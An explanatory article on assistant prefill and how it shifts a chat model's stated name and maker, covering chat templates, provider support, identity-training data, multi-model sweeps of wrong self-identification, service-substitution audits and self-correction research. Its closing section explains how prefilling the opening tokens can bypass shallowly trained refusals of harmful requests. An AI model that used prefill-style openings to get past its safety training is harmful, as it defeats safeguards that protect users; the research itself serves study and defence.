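# Assistant prefill and a chat model's stated identity

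## What prefill is and what counts as a stated identity

Assistant prefill is the practice of writing the first words of a chat model's reply for the model to continue. Developers use it mostly for practical purposes, such as making a reply begin in a certain format, but it can also change what a model states about itself. A chat model asked who it is usually gives its own name and its developer's name, which it learned in training. If the prefill is "I am Meridian-4, made by", some models continue as if that invented name were their own.

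Researchers have studied prefilled identity claims less than similar cases. Much of the closest evidence comes from experiments that put a false identity in a model's instructions or in a user's question, or that prefill a preference (such as indie games over blockbusters) without changing the model's name. Results from one of these set-ups may not apply to the others.

### How a conversation reaches the model

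A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on conversations. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run models with that company's software, a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens after this further training.

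The chat template is the rule that turns a conversation into such a sequence, giving each message a role. System messages contain instructions on how the model should act and usually come first, user messages contain what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each turn starts and whose it is. These markers vary between models, even those that share a base. Mistral-7B-Instruct marks the start and end of the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B, built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, labels each speaker. Both would perform far worse with the wrong markers.

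In ordinary use, the sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant turn, the part of the text reserved for the model's reply. Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Suppose a user asks "Who are you?" and the developer has prefilled the answer. In one common layout, the model receives a single string: a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the question, a marker that closes the turn, another opening marker, the word "assistant", and then "I am Meridian-4, made by". No closing marker follows, so the model's first token comes directly after "by". Nothing in the string shows that a person wrote the five prefilled words.

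Write *x* for the conversation up to the start of the reply, *p* for the prefill and *c* for the continuation. Without prefill, a model produces the whole reply with probability P(*p* | *x*) × P(*c* | *x*, *p*). With prefill, the first factor no longer applies, because the developer fixes *p* and the model generates only *c*, drawn from P(*c* | *x*, *p*). A model might almost never open a reply with "I am Meridian-4" on its own, but that low probability does not determine how it will finish the sentence when a developer prefills those words.

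Some services return only *c*, so the developer's program has to join it to the prefill. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, from the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that forwards requests to many providers, gives an example. The user asks who won the 2022 World Cup, the prefill is "Argentina", and the reply that comes back is "won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." In a transcript, "I am Meridian-4, made by Meridian Labs" looks like one claim from one speaker, but the model would have produced only "Meridian Labs". Whether it has taken on the identity in any fuller sense depends on what it writes after that.

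Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer, which gives a developer two places to insert the same sentence. Hugging Face explains that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason in that block before answering. If the developer prefills the reasoning instead, the block stays open and the model can reconsider before it answers.

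Some research uses "prefill" more broadly. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to inserted reasoning, to the first 25 or so words of an answer, and to a complete earlier assistant turn that the user then appears to respond to. Like prefill in the strict sense, a fabricated earlier turn attributes words to the model that it did not write. But the model then starts a new turn instead of continuing an unfinished one.

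### Four ways an identity can reach a model

A model's stated identity is the set of claims in its output about its name, its maker, and whether it is an AI. The usual version is the trained self-description, which the model learns in training and gives when nothing in the conversation suggests another.

The second route is a system prompt, which describes the assistant before the conversation begins and outside the assistant's own turns. The description is often true. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, recommends a system prompt for applications in which Claude should identify itself correctly, and suggests wording that gives the assistant's name, its creator and the current model version. A system prompt can also give Claude a false identity, such as "You are Meridian-4."

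In a leading question such as "You're Meridian-4, aren't you?", the user makes the claim. The model can confirm or correct it, and a correction contradicts only the user.

Prefill puts the claim in the first person inside the assistant turn. Of the four routes, only prefill presents the identity as something the model has already said. To deny it, the model has to contradict its own apparent words, and in the Meridian-4 example it has to do so mid-sentence.

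A model may go along with a false name for an unremarkable reason, and that reason differs by route. If the name comes from the system prompt, the model may simply be following instructions, since companies often rename the assistants they build. If it comes from a leading question, the model may be deferring to the user. If it comes from a prefill, the model may only be finishing the sentence grammatically. These explanations are harder to separate when an experiment combines routes, as developers have done in ordinary practice. For role-play, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide written for older models, recommends prefilling the character's name in brackets and also describing the role in the system prompt. If Claude then stays in character, either the prefill or the system prompt could be the cause.

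### What would make the claim true

The name, the maker and the claim to be an AI answer to different facts.

A model's name is correct if someone entitled to name it chose that name, as Anthropic did when it named one of its models Claude Opus 5.5. But a company may build a product on another company's model and call the product Meridian-4. "I am Meridian-4" is then true of the product but false of the underlying model, and anyone scoring the answer has to decide which one "I" refers to. A name given in a system prompt can reflect a real naming decision, so a model that uses it is not necessarily wrong.

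A model's maker is the company that trained it, and no later instruction changes that. The answer is less clear when more than one company contributed. Mistral AI trained Mistral-7B, and a Hugging Face team fine-tuned it to produce the chat model Zephyr-7B, so "Mistral AI made me" and "Hugging Face made me" would each be partly right. For most well-known models the maker is clear, and an answer that names an invented company is wrong for any model.

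Being an AI is a fact about what produces the text, so it is true of every chat model, whatever its product name. "I am a human being" is therefore false whenever a model gives it as a sincere answer. In a story or an agreed role-play, the same sentence belongs to a character, so it isn't a false statement by the model.

Some of these parts can be true and others false within a single reply. The prefill "I am Meridian-4, made by" fixes the name, leaves the model to fill in the maker, and doesn't specify whether the speaker is an AI. The model could continue with its real maker's name and go on to describe itself as an AI system, in which case only the prefilled name would be false. It seems better to report the name, the maker and whether the model says it is an AI separately than to record that it "accepted a false identity". Prefilling a claim doesn't affect whether it is true.

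### What prefill was for, and where it still works

Providers offered prefill mainly as a way to control output. A reply that starts with an opening brace tends to continue as JSON, a data format that programs can read, without a polite introduction. *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an example that opens the reply with the start of a Python code block so that the model writes only code. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, suggests prefill for a customer-service bot that must begin every message with the same greeting, and for finishing answers cut off by a length limit.

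Providers also advertised prefill for role-play, which makes ordinary practice quite similar to the Meridian-4 case. Moonshot AI demonstrates it with Dr. Kal'tsit, a character from the mobile game Arknights. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* has a prefill that labels the speaker as a French pirate assistant, to keep the model in both the language and the character. Even Anthropic's basic example, in which the user asks for a favourite colour, includes a true claim about identity, since the prefilled reply begins "As an AI assistant". So providers were already using the opening of a reply to set who was speaking, though for a purpose the developer had chosen and not to test how the model describes itself.

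Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill from its newer models. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, a request that ends in a partial assistant message returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* quotes the error, which ends "The conversation must end with a user message", and confirms that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models still accept a prefill. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reject prefills, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Using another company's servers does not necessarily avoid the error. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported it for Claude Opus 4.7 on the data platform Databricks. Anthropic says it made the change because its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary.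 It directs developers to the system prompt or to a feature that forces a reply to fit a given structure.

Older Claude models accept prefill only when extended reasoning is off, according to Anthropic's *预填充 Claude 的响应以获得更好的输出控制*, a Chinese edition of the prefill guide that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its example. Outside researchers can therefore prefill only Claude models from the 4.5 generation and earlier, with reasoning off, so their findings may not describe the models that Anthropic sells now. The newer models still accept assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. A developer cannot begin Claude Opus 5.5's reply with "I am Meridian-4", but can insert a finished earlier turn in which the assistant appears to have said it.

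Several other providers still offer prefill. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists it as a beta feature, with a separate field for prefilled reasoning, and gives deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro as the current models. Moonshot AI offers prefill on kimi-k3.1-pro as Partial Mode, and Alibaba Cloud uses the same name for the mode on its Qwen models. Mistral AI retains a setting to "force the model to start its answer by the content of the message". Huawei Cloud supports prefill for DeepSeek models that it hosts, according to documentation it updated in August 2026. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted inserted assistant text through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers.

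It is less clear whether OpenAI's service allows prefill. In *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes stopping a model whenever it writes "Chat", inserting "GPT", and asking it to continue as if it had written "ChatGPT" itself. This is a one-token prefill that happens to involve a model's name. The post is a question, so it does not by itself establish that OpenAI's service allows this.

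These restrictions don't apply to people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They control the token sequence and can end it wherever they like, though they may need to adjust the software. bibibi12345 pointed out in *Partial Mode Support* that the formatting script published with Kimi K3 treats a final assistant message as history and opens a new, blank one, although Moonshot AI's own service supports prefill for its models. Someone with the weights can bypass the script and write the sequence directly.

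### Terms for what happens inside a model

Everything so far concerns the model's input and output text. Some of the evidence about identity comes from researchers studying the model's internal representations, which are the information it carries in its activations while it processes the text.

An activation is a value the network computes at one layer as it processes a token. Researchers usually treat all the values at one layer for one token as a list of numbers *h*, which may have thousands of entries. A direction is a fixed pattern *v* across such a list. If the overlap *h*·*v* is high for French text and low for English text, *v* is a candidate for a "French" direction.

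A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. It often computes a weighted sum of the entries in *h* and compares the sum to a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present and readable, but not that the model uses it when writing.

To test whether a model uses a direction *v*, researchers change its activations *h* and observe the output. Steering adds a multiple of *v* during a run, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of *h* along *v* at that point in the model. If *v* has length one, *h* becomes *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. If ablating the supposed French direction makes a model answer French questions in English, the direction was affecting its output. If nothing changes, the model may never have relied on the direction, or may also carry the same information elsewhere.

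## How a chat model learns to say who it is

A chat model has no built-in record of its name, so the name has to come from training or from the conversation. In training, a model can pick up a name from text about other assistants, examples that teach it its own name, and replies that other models wrote. A product can also add a name in a system prompt. These sources often conflict, and some models give a wrong name even when nobody has tried to change it.

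### Pretraining text and identity examples

Developers assemble most pretraining text before the model exists, so it contains little or nothing about that model, though it contains a great deal about older assistants. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a March 2026 post about a test of 102 models, suggests that this explains the earliest wrong names. ChatGPT was then almost the only example of an AI assistant, so nearly every new model described itself as ChatGPT. Web text now covers many assistants, so a model can learn more names from it. A commenter on the post added that some models with only pre-2022 pretraining text call themselves Siri or Alexa if their later training data gives them no name. This is an informal remark, not an experimental result, but it fits the same explanation.

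Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, compared base models, which have had only the first stage of training (pretraining), with the instruct versions developers made from them. They used automatically generated prompts designed to get past a model's usual answer about itself, so their rates don't describe ordinary conversation. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B claimed to be another known assistant in 20.8% of attempts, and the instruct version in 0.1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 28.8% to 8.2%. It fell in all five pairs of models, which suggests that models learn other assistants' names in pretraining and that later training mostly replaces them.

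The later training includes identity examples, which are conversations in which an assistant correctly says who it is. Marin, an open project with developers from Stanford, Open Athena and other institutions, has published a large set of them. It contains 896,422 short conversations, all in English, with about 100 million tokens in total. In each one, a user asks about the model and the assistant replies from a fixed set of answers, such as "I am Marin's Latest MoE" or "I was trained by the Marin Community." (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a common model design.)

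Another model, GLM-5.2, wrote the users' questions and varied the tone, the situation and the phrasing. One user wants to cite the model in a paper, another is a journalist checking a description, and another asks in slang whether the company running the chat also built the model. Marin deliberately kept the wording of the assistant's answers almost the same.

The conversations also teach the model to correct users who misidentify it. If a user says that the assistant is Gemini, it says no, gives its own name and adds that Google did not train it. If a user asks about something the developers left unspecified, such as the release date, the assistant replies that the information is not known. Marin's training data includes material derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, and the assistant acknowledges this while still calling itself Marin's model.

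In these denials, the false name always comes from the user. Marin used fixed, correct text for the assistant's identity answers, so the data has no examples of an assistant starting to give a false name and then taking it back. A model would have to do that to correct a false prefill.

Marin intends the dataset as a small part of a pretraining mixture, so a developer can teach a model its name before fine-tuning. Other developers use far fewer examples. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open training recipe from 2024, includes 240 fixed identity examples (24 prompts, each repeated ten times) among roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a few examples late in training may have more effect than many spread through pretraining.

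### Other models' replies and hidden system prompts

Developers can also train a model on replies that a stronger model wrote, which researchers call distillation. This costs less than collecting replies from people and transfers some of the stronger model's abilities, but it can also transfer that model's name. If the replies include "I'm ChatGPT", the new model learns to say that too, unless the developer filters the line out or outweighs it with examples in which the new model states its own identity.

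People post conversations with assistants online, so ordinary web text now contains many replies from ChatGPT and its competitors. A new model may learn from these replies during pretraining, even if nobody set out to copy another model.

Many services also add a system prompt that the user can't see, and it may include the assistant's name. To measure the trained answer, a researcher therefore needs a service that adds nothing. One way to check is to send a single word such as "hi" and see how many tokens the service counts. If the total is higher than the number of tokens in the word and the template's markers, the service has probably added text.

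### Two sweeps of many models

Two researchers measured how often the trained answer is wrong by sending the same identity questions to many models. Neither used a system prompt or a prefill, and both left out services that appeared to add hidden text.

The March 2026 sweep tested 102 models with 32 prompts in English and Chinese. Some prompts were direct questions such as "What is your name?", some were plain greetings, and one gave the model's real name and asked it to confirm. The researcher repeated several prompts, making 56 calls per model. A script then searched the answers, and any reasoning the model displayed, for the names of other models and companies.

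*Some models don't identify with their official name* gives two totals for the models that claimed another identity at least once: 36 in its introduction and 38 in its results. The correct total is probably 38, because adding the 64 models that always identified correctly gives 102, the number tested. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%, Step 3.5 Flash at 27%, Mercury 2 at 23% and DeepSeek V3 at 16%. These rates may be slightly too high, since a script that searches for names could count a passing mention of another assistant, but many of the claims were explicit. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's reasoning included the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond", so it was using the wrong name before its visible answer began.

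The later sweep covered 190 models. It asked eight short questions in each of eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese) and sampled each one five times, for 320 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini, rather than a script, identified the name or maker that each answer claimed. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in at most three of its 320 answers (under 1%). Across all models, about 8% of answers were wrong, so a minority of models must account for most of the errors.

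The later sweep asked many more questions and used six more languages, so it was bound to catch more rare errors. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.5% of its answers has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 320 tries (1 − 0.995³²⁰), but only about 25% in 56. The rise from 38 of 102 models to about 60% therefore doesn't show that models are getting worse.

The rate of wrong names varied widely by language and was lowest for questions in English and highest for those in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave none in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Developers may write most of their identity examples in one or two languages, as Marin did, and the training may carry over imperfectly to others. Web text may add to the problem, because conversations with an AI are more likely to involve DeepSeek or Qwen in Chinese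 than in English, which makes those names likelier continuations in Chinese. In the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and said in answer to another that DeepSeek had developed it.

In the later sweep, the researcher also asked models the leading question "Are you X?" in English and Chinese, where X was one of ten real assistants from outside the model's own family. Some models agree with almost anything a user suggests, so the sweep included three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt, as controls. If a model says yes to "Claude" more often than to "Cobalt", its tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

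The widest range of models accepted the name Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama, although both are well known. A general habit of agreeing should have raised the rate for those two as well, so it seems to matter which name is offered. Still, accepting a name is weaker evidence than volunteering it.

A reader of the March post wondered what would happen if the researcher prefilled a wrong name and then asked the full set of identity questions. Neither sweep included this test, but they provide a baseline for it.

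### Stable and scattered wrong names

A model's error rate doesn't show whether it gives the same wrong name each time. Kimi K2, Kimi K2-0905 and Kimi K2.5, all from Moonshot AI, name Claude in about 95–100% of their wrong answers. The Allen Institute's OLMo instruct models name ChatGPT in their wrong answers with similar consistency. Perceptron Mk1 gives a wrong name in 88% of its answers, more than twice Kimi K2.5's rate in the March sweep, but it uses more than a dozen names, and the most common one accounts for less than half of the errors.

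Kimi K2.5 seems to have learned a particular wrong answer that competes with the right one. Perceptron Mk1 seems not to have learned any answer very well, so sampling picks a different plausible name each time. A single question can't distinguish these cases, because a model that answers "I'm Claude" might repeat it or say "I'm Gemini" on the next try.

This difference also affects how to interpret prefill experiments. If a model that gives many different names for itself continues from "I am Meridian-4", the prefill has changed very little, because the model had no settled answer. The same result would be more informative from a model that nearly always gives its correct name without a prefill.

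A model that consistently gives the same wrong name won't necessarily defend it. In the March sweep, the researcher asked a few models how they knew who they were, and what they would think if they learned their real names. Kimi K2.5 replied in one run that it would be sceptical, and in another that it would have to take the correction seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights. Kimi K2 Thinking was firmer, and described its identity as "a property of my system". Qwen3.5 Plus, which had named Google as its maker, accepted the correction at once. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is.

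### Types of identity confusion

A wrong name is only one of the mistakes that a model can make about itself. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, sorted what they call identity confusion into six types:

- Self-identification confusion: the model gives the wrong name or version.
- Creation confusion: it names the wrong maker.
- Relationship confusion: it claims a false connection with a company.
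- Reference confusion: it gives a link or document that belongs to another company's service.
- Capabilities confusion: it claims an ability that it lacks.
- Profile confusion: it describes its purpose or background vaguely or incorrectly.

The types overlap, so "I was developed by OpenAI" could be a creation error or a relationship error, depending on the question. Only the first three directly concern a model's stated name and maker, and none of them covers a model that claims to be human.

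Li and colleagues put 77 questions to 27 models and found identity confusion in seven (25.93%). Creation confusion was the most common type, at 63.13% of the cases, so a test that looked only for wrong names would have missed many of the errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the overall rate is weak evidence about current ones.

### Does a wrong name reveal the training data?

When Kimi K2.5 says that it is Claude, many people conclude that Moonshot AI trained it on Claude's outputs, and they may well be right. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Account records of that kind, if accurate, would be fairly direct evidence, much more so than a model's own statement.

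How much the statement is worth depends on a ratio:

P(says "I am X" | trained on X's outputs) ÷ P(says "I am X" | not trained on them)

If the ratio is well above 1, the statement supports the conclusion. If models often say "I am X" without any such training, the ratio is close to 1 and the statement is almost no evidence. ChatGPT is so prominent in web text that a model might easily produce its name as the most likely one for an AI assistant, so an occasional claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence. It is harder to explain in this way why a model would claim to be Claude and almost never give any other wrong name.

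Some wrong names cast doubt on the simple inference that a model was trained on the outputs of the model it names. If that always held, Anthropic must have trained Claude Sonnet 4.6 on DeepSeek's Chinese outputs. One reader of the March post asked whether that followed, and another called it "extremely unlikely". A model that calls itself Siri is even less likely to have been trained on Siri's outputs.

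A model can also learn from another model's outputs without claiming to be that model. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT outputs, and Lee and colleagues expected its answers to reveal this when they tried to get past its usual one. Instead, it mostly named Microsoft as its developer, or Microsoft and OpenAI together. In a separate test, they had a model rate how closely other models' replies resembled GPT-4o's on a scale from 1 to 5. Phi-4 scored 4.045, close to DeepSeek-V3's 4.102 and well above Llama 3.1 70B's 3.628. Phi-4 probably still named Microsoft because its developers had been careful with the identity data.

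Lee and colleagues nevertheless treat wrong names as a measure of distillation and conclude that base models are more distilled than instruct models. I don't think their data can support this.

An instruct model starts from the base model's parameters. A short period of further training can easily teach it a new answer to "Who are you?" but is unlikely to erase what the base model learned from other assistants. The fall in wrong names therefore fits a newly trained answer better than a fall in distillation.

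Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and also go too far. They compared how often each part of speech appeared in different models' outputs, found clear differences between the models with identity confusion, and concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations rather than signs of reuse. Such differences are good evidence that one model isn't a renamed copy of another, but a developer could still have trained one model on some of the other's replies.

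More recently, Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models indirectly by placing the identity question inside stories, hypothetical situations or images, with up to three follow-ups if the model avoided it. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a direct claim to a wrong identity, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest share. Most of the wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge scored the conversations, and a manual check found that it was inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged or role-played ones.

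The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Moonshot AI and Alibaba could have stopped using other models' outputs between those versions, but better identity training would produce the same fall with much less effort. Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible cause and describe their evidence about distillation as only correlational.

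If a model consistently gives the same specific wrong name for itself, it is reasonable to investigate how its developer trained it. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation, because a modest amount of identity training can remove the most visible trace of distillation.

### Why a name cannot verify a service

People also ask models for their names to check that they are getting the model they paid for. A company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one, and "What model are you?" looks like an easy test for this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put the question 500 times to each of four open-weight models and to each of their compressed versions.

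The answers contained only the model family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When Cai and colleagues asked for details such as the number of parameters, the models succeeded less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up a figure. A dishonest provider could therefore replace a large Llama model with a small one and still pass the test. The provider can also put the advertised name in a system prompt, or detect questions about identity and send them to the advertised model while using a cheaper one for everything else.

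An honest provider can fail the same test, since models in the sweeps gave wrong names even where nothing suggested a substitution. The rate of wrong names can also depend on who hosts the model. In the later sweep, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at similar rates through Anthropic's service and Amazon Bedrock, but at a significantly higher rate through Google Vertex. That difference could come from the hosting software, and it isn't evidence that Google was running another model.

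A better test, called fingerprinting, sends a model a set of prepared queries and compares its responses with those of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this method to audit 24 model services from three unofficial resellers. Eleven of the 24 failed to match the model they advertised. At two resellers, the responses sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

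To check the method, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own and secretly substituted the model in three of them. Fingerprinting was right in 96% of decisions and wrongly flagged an honest service in 3%. At that rate, 24 services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the eleven mismatches are probably real.

What the resellers were running instead is less certain. The supposed GPT-5 services scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official one on a difficult mathematics test, a smaller gap than one would expect from a 9-billion-parameter model. A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model's fingerprint, but they averaged about 37% on a medical exam on which the official service scored 83.82%.

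Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, a single question about identity reaches the advertised model 90% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that measures how surprising each response would be coming from the advertised model. An honest provider's settings, such as the amount of randomness, shift all the responses together, while a substitute model produces some responses that remain unusual under any of those settings. The test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services, and it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 substitution set-ups.

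## Why a supplied opening can displace the trained answer

Identity training teaches a model to answer "Who are you?" with its own name. When a prefill opens the reply with a different name, the model starts writing after the point where it would have given its own. It then has to continue from a false opening, which identity training examples rarely contain.

### Two different probabilities

Let *q* be the question "Who are you?" and *f* a false opening such as "I am Meridian-4." Identity training raises

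P(own name | *q*)

which is the probability that the model gives its own name when the reply is still empty. After a developer prefills *f*, the relevant quantity is

P(correction | *q*, *f*)

which is the probability that the model takes the false name back.

Training can raise P(own name | *q*) a great deal and hardly change P(correction | *q*, *f*). In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer adjusts the model so that each token of an example reply becomes more probable, given the question and the earlier tokens of that reply. The quantity that this process reduces, the loss, has one term for each token *y*ₜ:

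loss = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The reply in an identity example such as Marin's is correct throughout, so every token the model learns to predict follows correct text. This training makes "I am Meridian-4" a less likely opening, since the probabilities of all possible openings add up to one, but it gives the model no practice in continuing from that opening.

The two probabilities aren't fully independent, because the same parameters produce both. Training on correct answers may therefore also change what the model writes after a wrong one. A model that has learned to correct a user's false name might also correct a false name in its own turn. Nothing in the loss requires this, though, so it has to be tested.

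### A worked example

In this invented example, Models A and B each give their own name in 99% of answers to the plain question. A developer prefills "I am Meridian-4." and lets each model continue. In each new sentence, Model A corrects the name with probability 0.05 and Model B with probability 0.60, and neither returns to the false name after correcting it. The chance that a model has not corrected the name after *n* sentences is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is its chance of correcting it in each sentence.

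| Sentences after the prefill | Model A still holds the false name | Model B still holds the false name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 86% | 6% |
| 5 | 77% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.01% |

After five sentences, Model A still claims to be Meridian-4 in about 77% of replies (0.95⁵) and Model B in about 1% (0.40⁵). For Model A, a correction becomes more likely than not only after 14 sentences. Both models give the right name 99% of the time when asked the plain question, so their answers to it don't show this difference. Repeating the question wouldn't help much, because only one answer in a hundred starts with a wrong name, and most answers to "Who are you?" are too short to include a correction.

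Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, apply a more general version of this calculation to refusals. They treat a model's output as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and they assume that a model never leaves the refusal state once there. The worked example makes the same assumption about corrections and also assumes that *r* stays constant.

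Either assumption could be wrong. Each sentence written as Meridian-4 adds text consistent with the false name, which could make a correction less likely in the next sentence. If Model B's chance of correcting itself started at 0.60 and halved with every sentence, it would still be using the false name after five sentences in about 21% of replies, compared with 1% if the chance stayed at 0.60. A model might also correct itself and later return to the false name.

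### Why a model carries on

Writers don't usually give a name and then withdraw it in the next sentence, so a model that predicts text well will tend to keep a name that is already there. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's general tendency to continue whatever kind of reply it has started. Without this tendency, a model would lose its topic and style from one sentence to the next.

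*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related problem in systems that use a sequence model to choose actions. Such a system can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task. This happens when a hidden factor influenced the actions in the training data, so the actions there were evidence about that factor.

For identity, the hidden factor would be who is speaking. In training text, most speakers who write "I am Meridian-4" are Meridian-4. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the reply begins the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the speaker is the usual assistant rather than Meridian-4. Suppose also that Meridian-4 would open with those words half the time, and the usual assistant once in 10,000 times. Meridian-4 is then 5,000 times more likely to open this way, so the words change the odds to 5 to 1 that the speaker is Meridian-4.

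A model that predicts ordinary text well would give similar results even if it doesn't carry out this calculation. This also means that stronger identity training could make a false name either more or less influential. The name becomes stronger evidence that someone else is speaking if training makes the usual assistant less likely to misname itself, but it carries less weight if training makes other speakers less likely in the first place.

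A prefill is not evidence about the speaker, because a developer chose the words. *Shaking the foundations* concludes that a system should treat its own actions as interventions, meaning things someone set, and learn only from their effects. A chat model gets no signal that would let it treat a prefill this way. The paper also finds that systems don't mistake their own actions for evidence when there is no hidden factor, so a system prompt that gives the model's real name might weaken the effect of a false prefill. The paper is about control, so both applications to names are inferences.

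There is more direct evidence from wrong answers to problems. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as a prefill. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

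blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's turn) ÷ P(right final answer | error in the user's turn)

On average, 14 open models that don't reason before answering recovered from their own errors 64.5% less often than from the user's. This relative drop is called the blind spot. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 28.4% of its own would have a blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct these errors but usually didn't.

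Tsui attributes this largely to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, including one from the Tülu 3 family, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In one dataset of replies from reasoning models, the median example contained 170 such words.

The label on the turn also seems to matter in itself. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations when the error was its own and when it was the user's, then subtracted that average while the model processed its own error. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then corrected themselves more often, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that several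 training methods improve self-correction, but that this improvement doesn't explain why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

The 64.5% figure applies to errors a researcher inserted. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and missed, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This limitation matters less for prefilled names, which are also inserted text. A larger difference between sums and names is that a model can work out 1 + 1 again but can only recall its name. Also, 3 is always the wrong answer to 1 + 1, whereas a company may have good reason to call its assistant Meridian-4. Both differences could make corrections rarer for names than for sums.

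Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after its own error in 11.7% of cases with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. But a prefilled answer closes the reasoning block, so a reasoning model that starts from a false name may have no chance to correct it by reasoning.

### The shallow-alignment idea

Prefills can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so most research on how training affects different parts of a reply comes from work on safety. The central idea is due to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, one token position at a time. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ:

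D = Σ P(token | trained model) × log[P(token | trained model) ÷ P(token | base model)]

The sum is over every possible next token. In replies the trained models should not have given, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

One explanation is that training takes a shortcut. A base model can already continue a refusal, so training only has to make the model start one. Ordinary training also gives the model little practice at recovering from a bad opening. People who write example replies don't include such recoveries, and in reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies, bad openings soon become so rare that the model gets almost no feedback on them.

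In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of the first unwanted token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest of the reply, given that token, at 1. The whole unwanted reply then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model appears perfectly trained when it generates its own first token, but it will still complete the unwanted reply if a prefill supplies that token.

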